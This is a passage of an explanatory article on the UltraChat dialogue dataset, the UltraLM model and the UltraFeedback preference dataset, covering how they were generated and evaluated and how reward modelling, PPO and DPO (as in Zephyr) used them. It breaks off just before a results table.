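# UltraChat, UltraLM and UltraFeedback: synthetic training data for open chat models

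## How UltraChat was generated and UltraLM trained on it

UltraChat is a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT, UltraLM is a chat model, and UltraFeedback is a set of answers rated by GPT-4. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the OpenBMB community released all three in 2023 as part of an effort to build open counterparts to ChatGPT, meaning models whose weights anyone can download.

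THUNLP, Tsinghua's natural language processing group, dates from the 1970s, according to *Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University*, a page on WantWords, one of the group's own sites. Its head, Maosong Sun, is one of UltraChat's eight authors. OpenBMB (Open Lab for Big Model Base) develops open models and tools. On GitHub, OpenBMB names THUNLP and the company ModelBest as its founders, but in *About Us* it names Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

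A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers to prompts. Writing these examples by hand takes time and money, so in spring 2023 several groups turned to distillation, which is training on text or judgements from a stronger model, the teacher. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which cost less than $500 to generate. They limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibit using its models to develop competitors. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) was also fine-tuned from LLaMA, but on conversations that users had shared on the site ShareGPT.

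SFT needs one good answer per prompt. Other training methods need preference data, which are several answers to the same prompt with labels that show which is better. In AI feedback, a language model rather than a person supplies the ratings, rankings or critiques. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, in training data or in an evaluation.

### Three sources of opening lines

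Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, wanted a larger and more varied dataset than Alpaca's, but for privacy reasons they used no queries from real users. To get variety without them, they put most of their effort into the opening line of each dialogue, which sets the topic. They divided what people ask of an assistant into three sectors: questions about the world, creation and writing, and assistance on existing materials.

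Questions about the world came from two sources, one of which was a tree of topics. ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, such as technology, food and drink, or money and finance, and then 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It generated 10 questions for every subtopic and 10 more from each of those questions, which makes 99,000 to 165,000 questions in total.

The other source was Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The team took the 10,000 entities that occur most often in Wikipedia articles and created 5 general questions for each, "followed by 10 more specific questions and 20 extended questions". This wording is ambiguous. If the numbers are totals per entity, each entity yields 35 questions and the whole list yields 350,000. Adding the questions from the topic tree gives a pool of 449,000 to 515,000. The team says it filtered and sampled about 500,000 from the pool, which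 would leave almost nothing to filter out. If each general question had its own 10 specific and 20 extended questions, each entity yields 155 questions and the pool exceeds 1.5 million, which fits the description better.

For the writing sector, the team named 20 types of text, including poems, screenplays, legal contracts, recipes and program code. ChatGPT generated instructions for each type and then rewrote about 80% of them in more detail. The paper gives no total for this sector, but subtracting the other two sectors from the finished dataset leaves roughly 470,000 dialogues, assuming nearly all of the openings in those two sectors made it into the dataset.

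For conversations in which the assistant helps with an existing text, the team took texts from C4, a public collection of web pages, and sorted them into the same 20 types by keywords in each page's address. It collected 100,000 passages, and ChatGPT generated five instructions for each, such as a request to summarize or translate. The team then used seven simple templates to join each instruction and its passage into one message, which produced 500,000 openings. The figure of 100,000 passages comes from the version for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and is consistent with this total. The May 2023 preprint by Ding and colleagues gives 10,000 passages, which would produce only 50,000 openings, but it reports the same total of 500,000.

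### Two instances of ChatGPT in conversation

Ding and colleagues found that when they asked ChatGPT to turn an opening line into a whole dialogue in one request, the results were satisfactory but short on information. They thought this use lost the benefit of ChatGPT's training with human feedback. OpenAI had presumably rewarded the model for answering a user, not for writing both sides of a conversation. In their example, the user asks about the benefits and risks of coffee. In the dialogue from a single request, the answer is one short paragraph, and the user then asks how much coffee counts as moderate. In the UltraChat version, the answer lists five benefits, five risks and seven tips, and the user then mentions feeling jittery in the morning and asks what to do about it.

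Two separate instances of ChatGPT generated each UltraChat conversation. One received the opening line and wrote the assistant's answer. The other received the conversation so far, with instructions to act as the user, and wrote the next question or request. The team alternated between the two for three to seven rounds.

When the instance playing the user received only the dialogue history, it tended to start acting as the assistant. The EMNLP paper calls this "role confounding" (the preprint calls it "role exchange"). It quickly spoils a dialogue because both instances then act as assistants and neither asks for anything. To prevent this, the team explicitly prompted the user instance to adopt one of various user personalities. In dialogues about world questions, the team also asked it for concise and meaningful responses that took account of the conversation so far. In the writing dialogues,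 the team kept reminding it that the purpose was to produce and refine a piece of writing.

The team then filtered the dialogues. ChatGPT was too polite when playing the user, so they removed lines such as "Thank you" and the "You're welcome" that followed. The paper describes the rest of the filtering only as ensuring overall quality. The filter was light by later standards, since Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, kept only about 200,000 of the dialogues for its own model, Zephyr.

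### Size, variety and the human check

The finished dataset has 1,468,352 English dialogues. They average 3.8 turns (each a user message and a reply) and 1,467 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), for a total of about 2.15 billion tokens. Alpaca's 52,002 single exchanges total fewer than 5 million tokens. SODA, an earlier collection of synthetic small talk, has slightly more dialogues than UltraChat, but they average only 232 tokens.

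Ding and colleagues also measured the variety of the data. UltraChat scored highest of the eight datasets they compared on lexical diversity, which measures how little a text repeats its words, with 74.3 against 42.8 for Alpaca. To measure topic diversity, they drew 10,000 samples from each dataset and computed how close the samples were to one another in an embedding space, where texts on similar subjects have similar coordinates. A lower score means more varied topics, and UltraChat's 0.702 was second to the 0.692 of GPT4All, a set of single exchanges. ChatGPT rated the coherence of UltraChat's dialogues at 9.06 out of 10, level with the Baize dataset, but this score deserves little weight because ChatGPT was grading its own output.

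For a better test, the team drew 500 dialogues, 300 about world questions and 100 from each of the other sectors, and had two trained annotators score each one independently. The annotators marked every assistant reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They then gave the whole dialogue one mark for coherence (whether it flows logically) and one for consistency (whether the assistant contradicts itself). A dialogue of K rounds needed 3K + 2 marks from each annotator and took about ten minutes.

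| Measure | Questions about the world | Creation and writing | Existing materials | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.893 | 0.960 |
| Honest | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Harmless | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coherent | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Consistent | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.988 |

The only clear drop in scores was in helpfulness for dialogues about existing materials. The simulated user often asked for information that the passage did not contain, and the assistant replied that it could not answer, which annotators rated as honest but not very helpful. The writing and existing-materials dialogues also scored lower on coherence and consistency than the world questions. Ding and colleagues see a trade-off, because tighter instructions to the simulated user make the conversation less natural.

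Two features of the design inflate the scores. World questions make up 60% of the sample but only about a third of the dataset, and weighting the three sectors equally would give a helpfulness score of about 0.947. Annotators could also skip dialogues that required expert knowledge or were hard to verify, where false statements are most likely to go unnoticed. The honesty score of 0.992 therefore applies to claims that a careful non-specialist can check.

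Agreement between the annotators was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.358. Kappa corrects the observed rate of agreement, p_o, for the rate expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

When nearly every mark is a 1, chance agreement is very high, so kappa can be low even though the annotators seldom differ. Suppose, to simplify, that each annotator gave full marks 95% of the time and a lower mark otherwise. They would agree in 90.5% of cases by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.358 would mean they actually agreed in about 94%. The low kappa therefore does not overturn the finding that most replies were acceptable. But it does mean that the two annotators often disagreed about which replies were flawed, which makes small differences between sectors uncertain.

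### Training UltraLM

UltraLM is Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-13B, after SFT only on UltraChat. Ding and colleagues split each dialogue into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, which is long enough to hold the average dialogue whole. They trained the model on 128 Nvidia A100 data-center GPUs with a batch size of 512.

The model read both sides of the conversation, but only the assistant's replies counted towards the training loss. Writing x_t for the token at position t, and A for the positions that belong to assistant replies, the quantity to minimize is the usual cross-entropy restricted to A:

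L(θ) = − Σ_{t ∈ A} log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The model thus uses the user's messages as context for predicting each reply but is not trained to produce them. This is desirable for an assistant, given that ChatGPT had trouble keeping the two roles apart.

### The first evaluations

The preprint and the EMNLP paper describe the same model under different names and report different numbers. The preprint calls the model UltraLLaMA and uses ChatGPT as the judge. The EMNLP paper calls it UltraLM, uses GPT-4 as the judge, and includes a stronger rival, WizardLM-13B, in the comparison. WizardLM-13B is a LLaMA model trained on 250,000 instructions that ChatGPT had rewritten over several rounds to make them more complex.

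Ding and colleagues ran three main tests for the EMNLP version. In the first, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 on a question set they had put together from Vicuna's test questions and 300 more that GPT-4 had generated. The second was AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts from several older test sets. GPT-4 compares a model's answer to each prompt with one from text-davinci-003, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The third test averaged scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (everyday inference), MMLU (academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

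| Model | Own questions (1–10) | AlpacaEval wins | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.31 | 86.09% | – |
| UltraLM-13B | 9.00 | 76.09% | 60.95 |
| WizardLM-13B | 8.95 | 75.31% | 60.19 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.78 | 70.43% | 58.83 |
| Alpaca-7B | 8.04 | 26.46% | 53.00 |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 7.49 | – | 55.98 |

These results are from June 2023 and are now only of historical interest. UltraLM then ranked above every other open model on the paper's AlpacaEval list, including some several times its size, but below GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT.

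UltraLM's lead over WizardLM could easily be due to chance. On the paper's own question set, the lead is 0.05 points, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across questions. With roughly 380 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.10, twice the lead, if the two sets of scores were independent. Both models answered the same questions, which probably reduces the error somewhat. On AlpacaEval, the lead is 0.78 percentage points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. UltraLM's lead over Vicuna on AlpacaEval is nearly six points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

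The results also depended on how the team asked GPT-4 to judge the answers. When it compared them in pairs, UltraLM beat WizardLM by 50.9% to 22.3% and Vicuna by only 39.1% to 30.7%, with the rest ties. Vicuna was the stronger rival in these comparisons, but WizardLM was ahead of Vicuna when answers were scored separately. Changing the judge also had large effects. In the preprint by Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the weakest model, Dolly, 7.15 and UltraLLaMA 9.02. GPT-4 gave Dolly 4.04. Alpaca's results also varied between evaluations. Taori and colleagues found it level with text-davinci-003, by 90 wins to 89, in a blind comparison by five of its own authors, but on AlpacaEval's questions GPT-4 preferred it to text-davinci-003 only about a quarter of the time.

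Ding and colleagues write that their evaluation prompt for GPT-4 puts correctness first, but the prompt in their appendix asks for a rating of quality, helpfulness, level of detail and harmlessness, and does not mention correctness. For these tests UltraLM ran with a system prompt, a standing instruction ahead of the conversation, that told it to be "more informative, detailed, and polite". UltraLM with this prompt beat UltraLM without it in 49.1% of comparisons and lost in 18.9%. That margin of about 30 percentage points, produced by a single instruction about style, is roughly the same as UltraLM's margin over WizardLM in the paired comparisons (about 29 points). On the factual questions the gain was mostly in detail, because the version without the prompt had got only one of them wrong. The choice of questions may also have helped UltraLM, since GPT-4 wrote most of them and many test commonsense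 and general knowledge, the areas that UltraChat's world questions cover most thoroughly.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, which are scored without a judge, UltraLM averaged about five points higher than untuned LLaMA-13B, but the gains were very uneven. TruthfulQA rose by 12.1 points, about three fifths of the total gain, while MMLU rose by 4.4, ARC-Challenge by 2.8 and HellaSwag by 0.6. Ding and colleagues suggest that the world questions explain the improvement, but they trained no model without that sector, so this remains a guess.

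Reasoning was UltraLM's clearest weakness. It scored 6.80 on the reasoning questions in the team's own test set, well below WizardLM's 8.20 and ChatGPT's 9.13. Untuned LLaMA-13B scored 6.73, so training on 1.5 million dialogues had barely improved its reasoning. The evidence on mathematics is mixed. UltraLM's 8.77 on the team's own mathematics questions was the best score of any open model, but those questions include some that a model can answer from memory, such as the series expansion of eˣ. On Evol-Instruct, a test of 218 instructions from the WizardLM project, UltraLM averaged 102.8% of WizardLM's score across all categories but only 79.3% in mathematics, its worst category. The team had not deliberately generated any mathematical problems for UltraChat.

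All these tests consist of single questions, even though UltraChat's main distinction was its long conversations. The team promised tests of multi-turn dialogue in the preprint, but the EMNLP version has none. LMSYS introduced a suitable test, MT-Bench, in June 2023. In it, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Developers of later open models commonly reported MT-Bench scores alongside AlpacaEval results.

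### Releases and later versions

The project's page, *Ultra Project*, dates UltraChat to 3 April 2023. According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, the team created its GitHub repository the same day, so the date may mark the start of publication rather than the completion of the dataset. The preprint followed in May, and the EMNLP conference took place in Singapore in December.

The project page dates UltraLM-13B's release to 3 June, but the history of OpenBMB's *UltraLM-13b* (2023) on Hugging Face begins on 26 June, which is the safer date for the public release. The project page also records that UltraLM ranked first on AlpacaEval on 28 June. This can only mean first among open models, since the paper's table places UltraLM fourth.

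OpenBMB released the model as delta weights, the differences between UltraLM and LLaMA-13B. According to the model card, *UltraLM-13b*, users have to combine them with the original LLaMA weights and abide by Meta's license. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automated posting for the model's page, lists a benchmark average of 25.25 and an ARC score of 29.44 for UltraLM-13B, about half of what untuned LLaMA reaches in the paper. These scores seem misleading, because the evaluation most likely ran on the deltas alone.

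Two more versions followed, the first of which, UltraLM-65B, starts from the largest LLaMA model and uses the same training data. The project page dates it to August 2014, evidently a misprint for 2023. UltraLM-13B-v2.0, dated 18 September 2023, starts from Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, and adds reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback to the SFT on UltraChat. The European Open Source AI Index's *UltraLM* (2026) entry lists the older Llama-13B as its base, but the project page is closer to the source. OpenBMB documented this version thinly, and its model card, *UltraLM-13b-v2.0*, is empty.

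## How UltraFeedback collected GPT-4's ratings, and what they trained

UltraLM learned only from single example answers, with no information about which of two answers is better. In 2023 most public preference datasets were small, covered a single task such as summarization, or recorded only community votes. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger and more general dataset, for which GPT-4 replaced human annotators. Ning Ding, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun worked on both UltraChat and UltraFeedback.

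### One prompt, four answers

The team took its prompts from six existing collections, some of which it chose because they expose particular weaknesses in models. It used every question in TruthfulQA and in FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. It sampled 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. The rest came from FLAN, which turns older language-processing tasks into instructions. The team took 3,000 prompts that call for step-by-step reasoning from one part of FLAN, and ten prompts per task from three other parts, leaving out very long ones.

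The team then removed 48 prompts that shared a run of 13 words with AlpacaEval or two other test sets, and 63,967 remained. TruthfulQA stayed in although it is itself a benchmark, which later became a contamination problem. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, a paper on training with tied answers, give each source's share of the prompts:

| Source | Type of prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Older language-processing tasks | 32.73% |
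| ShareGPT | Messages from real ChatGPT users | 31.19% |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that ChatGPT made more complex | 15.63% |
| UltraChat | Synthetic dialogue openings | 15.52% |
| FalseQA | Questions with false premises | 3.66% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions about common misconceptions | 1.27% |

For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool had three commercial models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard) and ten from the LLaMA line: two sizes of UltraLM, three each of WizardLM and Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna-33B and Alpaca-7B. The other four were MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B. For a ShareGPT prompt about when experts generally think it is best to take vitamin D supplements, the team drew Falcon-40B-Instruct, GPT-4, Llama 2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B.

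The team also added a randomly chosen principle to each model's system prompt to make the answers more varied. They wrote one principle each for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and "verbalized calibration", an instruction to end the answer with a confidence percentage. GPT-4 wrote ten more of each kind, for a total of 44. The principles the team chose from depended on the source of the prompt. The models produced 255,864 answers, four short of the full number.

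The mixture of model families and sizes matters because a reward model learns whatever separates better answers from worse ones. If one family had written all the good answers, the reward model could learn to recognize that family's phrasing and layout. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists each model's average rating out of 5, and the ratings vary within families. WizardLM averages 3.45 at 7 billion parameters, 3.91 at 13 billion and 4.15 at 70 billion, while Llama 2-Chat ranges from 3.41 to 3.92. Size alone does not predict quality, since Falcon-40B-Instruct (2.60) ranks below Alpaca-7B (2.98).

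The mixing does not fully remove the link between style and quality. GPT-4 and ChatGPT have average ratings of 4.50 and 4.48, well ahead of third place, so an answer in the style of OpenAI's models is still likely to have a high rating. Because four models are drawn at random from 17 for each prompt, at least one of these two appears in about 43% of the prompts.

### Two separate annotations

GPT-4 annotated every answer twice, with different instructions and on different scales.

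In the first annotation, the team gave GPT-4 the prompt and all four answers together so that it would judge them consistently. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities and explained its ratings in writing. Instruction-following means that the answer meets the task's goal and any restrictions, and helpfulness means that it is useful and correct. Truthfulness means that it contains no invented facts or contradictions, and honesty means that it expresses any uncertainty the model has. The team wrote a standard for each quality, describing what each score means. For instruction-following, an irrelevant answer gets a 1, an answer that meets either the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other (or departs slightly from both) gets a 3, and an answer that meets every requirement gets a 5.

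For the vitamin D prompt, GPT-4 gave Falcon's two-sentence answer a 3 for instruction-following because it lacked detail. It gave its own answer a 4 because it could have had more detail. It gave the much longer answers from Llama 2 and UltraLM a 5 each.

In the second annotation, GPT-4 received one answer at a time. Its instructions were to act as a teacher, write specific, constructive feedback without revealing the correct answer, and then score the answer's overall quality from 1 to 10. GPT-4 gave this overall score separately, without the other answers for comparison, so it is not an average of the four ratings and can disagree with them. Other developers later found labelling errors in the overall scores.

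The first annotation produced about a million ratings, and the second produced 255,864 critiques averaging 143 tokens. UltraFeedback has at least twice as many compared pairs as any other dataset in Cui and colleagues' comparison, where the next largest, Anthropic's human-labelled Helpful dataset, has 118,263. But it has fewer critiques than SelFee, which their table lists as having 316,026, so their description of UltraFeedback as at least twice as large as the other preference and critique datasets is true of pairs but not of critiques.

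### From ratings to pairs

Four answers form six pairs, so 63,967 prompts could yield at most 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues used 340,025, which is 11.4% fewer. They ranked the answers by averaging each one's four ratings. Ties probably explain the missing pairs, because two answers with the same average can't be ranked against each other. For example, if answers were rated only on instruction-following, the vitamin D answers (3, 4, 5 and 5) would yield five usable pairs and one tie. This is an inference, but it fits the reward model's training, in which every UltraFeedback pair has a score difference above zero.

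Ties are common in the dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, notes that GPT-4 often gives identical scores to answers of nearly equal quality. Guo and colleagues found equal scores in 17.0% of about 383,000 pairs, which is more than the 11.4% missing here. They may have counted a different score, because both answers in their example of a tie have 8.5, which is only possible on the 10-point scale of the overall scores.

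Rating four random answers to every prompt also produces many comparisons that are of little use for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generates answers with 30 open models but has a judge compare only two per prompt. A reward model, updated as the labels come in, predicts each answer's quality and how uncertain that prediction is. The paper's two new methods use these predictions to pick pairs likely to differ widely in quality. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from earlier selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

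### UltraRM and its loss

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single quality score. The usual way to train one assumes that the chance of one answer being preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Melikidze and colleagues write as:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r_φ(x, y_c) − r_φ(x, y_r))

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and r_φ is the reward model with adjustable weights φ. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 corresponds to 50%, a difference of 1 to 73% and a difference of 2 to 88%.

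UltraRM is Llama 2-13B with this kind of training. Cui and colleagues adopted the loss that Meta had used for its own Llama 2 reward models, which adds a margin m:

L(φ) = −log σ(r_φ(x, y_c) − r_φ(x, y_r) − m)

The margin m is the difference between the two annotated scores, rescaled to lie above 0 and no higher than 1. For other datasets that record only which answer won, m is 0. Suppose UltraRM scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one. If GPT-4 rated the two almost equally and m is 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If GPT-4 rated them far apart and m is 1, the loss is 0.69, the same as if UltraRM had scored both answers equally and there were no margin. Training therefore pushes UltraRM's scores further apart when GPT-4's ratings differ more.

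The team trained three versions. UltraRM-UF used only UltraFeedback, with the average of the four ratings as the score. UltraRM added three public datasets: Anthropic Helpful, OpenAI's summarization comparisons and Stanford SHP, which derives preferences from community votes. UltraFeedback supplied 45% of the 749,702 pairs in this mixture. UltraRM-Overall, apparently trained on the same mixture, replaced the average of the four ratings with GPT-4's overall score. The test was how often each version preferred the same answer as people did in four datasets:

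| Dataset | UltraRM-UF | UltraRM-Overall | UltraRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| OpenAI summarization | 66.8% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Average | 66.8% | 69.9% | 71.0% |

Almost none of UltraRM's higher average comes from better generalization. Almost all of its gain over UltraRM-UF came on three of the four tests, which draw on the same sources as the added data. On WebGPT, which compares answers to search-based questions and was not in the training data, the extra 410,000 pairs raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. UltraRM-UF is the more informative result because it was trained without human preferences from any of the four datasets. Its average was 7.5 points higher than that of Ziya, the best open reward model with results on all four tests. But a smaller open model from the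 OpenAssistant project scored higher than UltraRM-UF on Anthropic Helpful (67.6%) and summarization (72.1%).

UltraRM's accuracy of 66% to 71% doesn't by itself confirm that UltraFeedback's labels are noisy, although *When Data is the Algorithm* takes it that way. The tests use labels from other datasets, which contain noise of their own and reflect different tasks. According to Cui and colleagues, even qualified human annotators agree with each other only about 70% of the time.

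Replacing the four ratings with the overall score lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average, with most of the drop on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings for separate qualities may be more precise than a single number, and that GPT-4 may have judged more consistently when given all four answers at once. They ran no experiment to distinguish between these explanations. The errors in the overall scores may also have contributed.

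The team also used the written critiques to train another version of Llama 2-13B, called UltraCM, to write feedback on answers. GPT-4 rated UltraCM's critiques 5.92 out of 7 on average across nine sets of prompts, compared with 6.17 for ChatGPT and 5.41 for the next best model, SelFee-13B. This comparison favors UltraCM because GPT-4 wrote all of its training examples. In one example, UltraCM correctly pointed out that a hotel stay in a math problem lasted 17 hours, not 13, but still rated the incorrect answer 6 out of 10.

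### Better answers without training: best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the chat model unchanged. The chat model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Cui and colleagues had UltraLM-13B generate 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and used UltraRM to choose among them. With a single answer, UltraLM beat text-davinci-003 in 76.53% of comparisons. Choosing from two answers raised this to 84.64%, and choosing from all 16 raised it to 91.54%. The second answer therefore added about eight points, and the next 14 together added about seven. The drawback is that the model has to generate 16 answers for each one the user sees.

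GPT-4 was the judge on AlpacaEval and also the source of UltraRM's main training data, so the experiment shows that UltraRM can predict GPT-4's preferences on new prompts. The experiment is weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers UltraRM chose. Cui and colleagues also write that UltraRM does not use length as a shortcut, but they base this on a single example, which is not enough to establish it. For a question about Python, the answer UltraRM chose from 16 was shorter than the one it chose from two.

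### Training against the reward model: PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the chat model itself. The model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a limit on how far each update can go. Melikidze and colleagues give the standard objective, which training tries to maximize:

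J(θ) = E[r_φ(x, y) − λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)]

Here π_θ is the chat model being trained, with weights θ, and y is its answer to the prompt x. E is the average over prompts and answers. KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the model before PPO, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. Without the penalty, the chat model could learn to write strange text that scores well, because a reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those in its training data.

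Cui and colleagues ran 80 rounds of PPO on UltraLM-13B, with UltraFeedback's prompts and 512 answers per round. That is about 41,000 answers in total, fewer than the dataset has prompts. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of a fixed opponent on three tests:

| Test | Opponent | UltraLM-13B wins | Wins after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | text-davinci-003 | 80.7% | 86.3% |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT | 40.4% | 57.8% |
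| UltraChat's own questions | ChatGPT | 38.2% | 64.9% |

The average win rate rose from about 53% to 69.7%, the highest of any open model in the comparison. But the preprint's figures for UltraLM's wins, ties and losses on Evol-Instruct add up to 106%, so at least one of them is wrong.

The gains were largest on the tests most similar to the training prompts. Nearly a third of those prompts came from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. On AlpacaEval, UltraLM with PPO only matched WizardLM-13B-v1.1 and scored below Vicuna-33B (89.0%), a later version of WizardLM-13B (89.2%) and Llama 2-70B-Chat (92.7%).

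UltraLM's starting score on AlpacaEval also varies between runs. Ding and colleagues reported 76.09%, the best-of-n experiment started at 76.53%, and the PPO comparison uses 80.7%, which appears to come from the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. The best-of-n experiment used a temperature of 1, which makes word choice more random than the 0.7 used for the PPO comparison. The starting scores differ by more than four points, which is not much less than the 5.6 points PPO added on this test.

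PPO had little effect on what the model knew. Its average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense and reading comprehension, which are scored without a judge, rose from 63.3 to 64.3. Cui and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes answers more preferable but barely changes the model's capability. Reasoning and mathematics also remained UltraLM's two weakest areas on UltraChat's questions, although its reasoning score rose from 71.0% to 78.8% of ChatGPT's and its mathematics score from 89.7% to 93.0%.

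Cui and colleagues attribute the weakness in mathematics and code partly to the small number of relevant prompts in the dataset. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses UltraFeedback for training, supports this. In its breakdown of the sources, mathematics appears only in FLAN's step-by-step reasoning prompts, less than 5% of the dataset, and coding only in Evol-Instruct. All the prompts are single-turn, so UltraFeedback has no ratings of how well a model handles a follow-up question. Cui and colleagues attribute this to limited time and budget. They also added no prompts specifically about safety, and warn that their released models could still produce toxic or unethical answers.

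## How ratings became training pairs for Zephyr and later models

In *Zephyr* (October 2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face trained a strong chat model using UltraFeedback. They started from Mistral 7B, then the best base model of its size, and fine-tuned it on UltraChat. They then turned UltraFeedback's ratings into pairs of better and worse answers and trained the model on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Unlike PPO, DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or a steady supply of new answers during training. Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

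### A smaller UltraChat

The team first ran SFT on all 1.47 million UltraChat dialogues. The resulting model had two faults that came from the training data. It often capitalized words incorrectly, and it began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

The team used simple rules to correct the capitalization, which was wrong in about 5% of the dataset. They then filtered out the unwanted disclaimers and selected for helpfulness, which left about 200,000 dialogues, or 14% of the original. Tunstall and colleagues give no test scores for the first model, so their evidence for filtering is the faults they saw in its answers. Other developers later used this smaller set, UltraChat-200k, in place of the full one.

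### From four answers to one pair

DPO trains on pairs of answers, but UltraFeedback has four rated answers per prompt. Binarization reduces them to one chosen and one rejected answer. Tunstall and colleagues chose the answer with the highest score and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They did this instead of always rejecting the lowest-rated answer because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder task for the model. A randomly picked answer is often nearly as good as the chosen one, so the model can't succeed just by learning to avoid terrible answers.

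This rule keeps only one of the six possible pairs per prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, found little benefit in keeping more pairs and more benefit in adding new prompts. Its team trained on about 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 UltraFeedback pairs, all from the same prompts. Training on the largest set gave about the same average score as training on the smallest, and scores on mathematics and AlpacaEval fell slightly as pairs were added.

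Binarization also discards how much better one answer scored than the other. UltraRM's loss included a margin to account for this, but the DPO loss treats narrow and clear wins the same way.

### How DPO learns from a pair

PPO looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective. For any reward r, they write the best possible model π* as:

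π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model thus takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. The constant β sets how strongly the reference model holds it back, the role that λ plays in the PPO formula. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical, but taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

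r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Replacing π* with the model in training, π_θ, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L(θ) = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

As before, y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The reward formula in the Zephyr paper omits the logarithm in front of the probability ratio. This is evidently a misprint, because the paper's training objective includes it.

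Suppose, partway through training, the log ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With Zephyr's β of 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The implied probability that the chosen answer is better is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

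Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is stronger when the model is more wrong about the pair. In the example, the update's weight is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on changes relative to the reference model, so a low loss does not mean that the model is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared the average log probability per token of the two answers after DPO. The chosen answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

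### What DPO added to Zephyr

The finished model, Zephyr-7B, had one epoch of SFT (a full pass through the data) and three of DPO. It outscored Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback, on MT-Bench but not on AlpacaEval:

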